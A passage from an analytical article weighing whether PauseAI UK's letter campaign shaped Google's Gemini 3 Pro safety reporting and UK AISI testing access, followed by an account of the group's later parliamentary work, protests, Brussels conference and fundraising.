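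Google and the institute were also growing closer. Three weeks after the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, Isaac and Larter announced that the two had agreed to share models, data and ideas and do joint research on subjects such as monitoring how AI systems reason. The two sides must have been discussing this in the autumn, when it would have been awkward for Google to withhold its most important new model. The letter could have made both sides keener on an agreement, but the British government had its own reasons to want one.

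The new laws explain the longer and faster reports better than the campaign does, as some of Google's language suggests. The Gemini 3 Pro report refers to Google's "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", using the AI Act's term. Version 3.1 of the framework adds a description of Google's internal governance and discusses when a "substantial modification" to a model calls for a new assessment. California's SB 53 requires developers to cover both subjects in their frameworks. But SB 53 was not yet in force when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and neither law required Google to give a British institute early access.

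Google wrote in Argon's safety report, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it expanded its reporting because the capabilities of frontier models "are advancing quickly". This explanation is plausible, because Argon came much closer to Google's danger levels than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. It does not rule out an effect from the campaign, since companies rarely admit to giving in to protesters.

The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that Google named its outside testers when it launched Gemini 3. Its announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro had not mentioned safety, but at the Gemini 3 launch it disclosed that UK AISI had been given early access and listed the same three testers it had named to TIME. No law required it to name them. Google had already done so once because of the letter, so it had little reason to keep them secret, and it had an obvious reason to advertise outside access after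 the lack of it had caused embarrassment.

The campaign probably had some effect on what Google told the public about its testers, though TIME and Fortune deserve part of the credit. There is much less reason to think the campaign changed who got the model and when. Google or the institute could settle this by saying when they arranged the testing of Gemini 3 Pro. If they agreed to it before 29 August, the letter could not have been the cause.

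### What PauseAI gained

The campaign had a clearer effect on PauseAI UK's standing in Westminster than on Google. According to Miller, no prominent politician was associated with PauseAI before 2025. After the letter, the group could go back to 63 parliamentarians who had already agreed with it once. In October, it held a screening in Parliament of a documentary about SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI bill. In December, it helped organise the Westminster Hall debate.

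It has since used these contacts for proposals that have little to do with Google's safety reports. One is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a way to inform UK AISI of cyber-attacks that use AI in new ways. Another is a law to make developers liable for harm caused by AI. Miller thinks this is the most useful law Britain could realistically pass in the short term.

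The group's protests grew too. Around 300 people marched through King's Cross in February 2026, past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI UK organised the march with others, including Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harm AI is already doing. Miller considers this coalition a success in itself, because people worried about present harms and people worried about future catastrophe have often been rivals. The march also got much better press coverage than the June protest, including reports in the Independent, the Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review.

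Miller says attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months. A rise from about 60 people in June 2025 to 300 eight months later would mean doubling every three and a half months. But Miller also says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers at the later protest, so PauseAI's share was probably no more than 150. That gives a doubling time of about six months, close to his figure. The trend is still based on very few protests, and the June crowd included many people who had come to London for PauseAI's conference.

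The growth is weak evidence that the Google campaign in particular attracted people. Miller expects progress in AI to be the main reason people join, and AI advanced a lot between the two protests. The march was also not about the Seoul commitments.

PauseAI also built connections outside Britain. Its second conference, in Brussels in February 2026, ended with a public event in the European Parliament. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and Brando Benifei, who had a leading role in writing the AI Act. Benifei argued that the EU could extend its code of practice to models that companies use only internally, which would cover some risks that a rule about public releases misses.

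Donations came in more slowly. PauseAI's international organisation had agreed to fund the British branch only until the end of June 2026, after which the branch would need to raise about £100,000 a year itself. Shortly before that deadline, Miller said his appeal had raised about £5,000.
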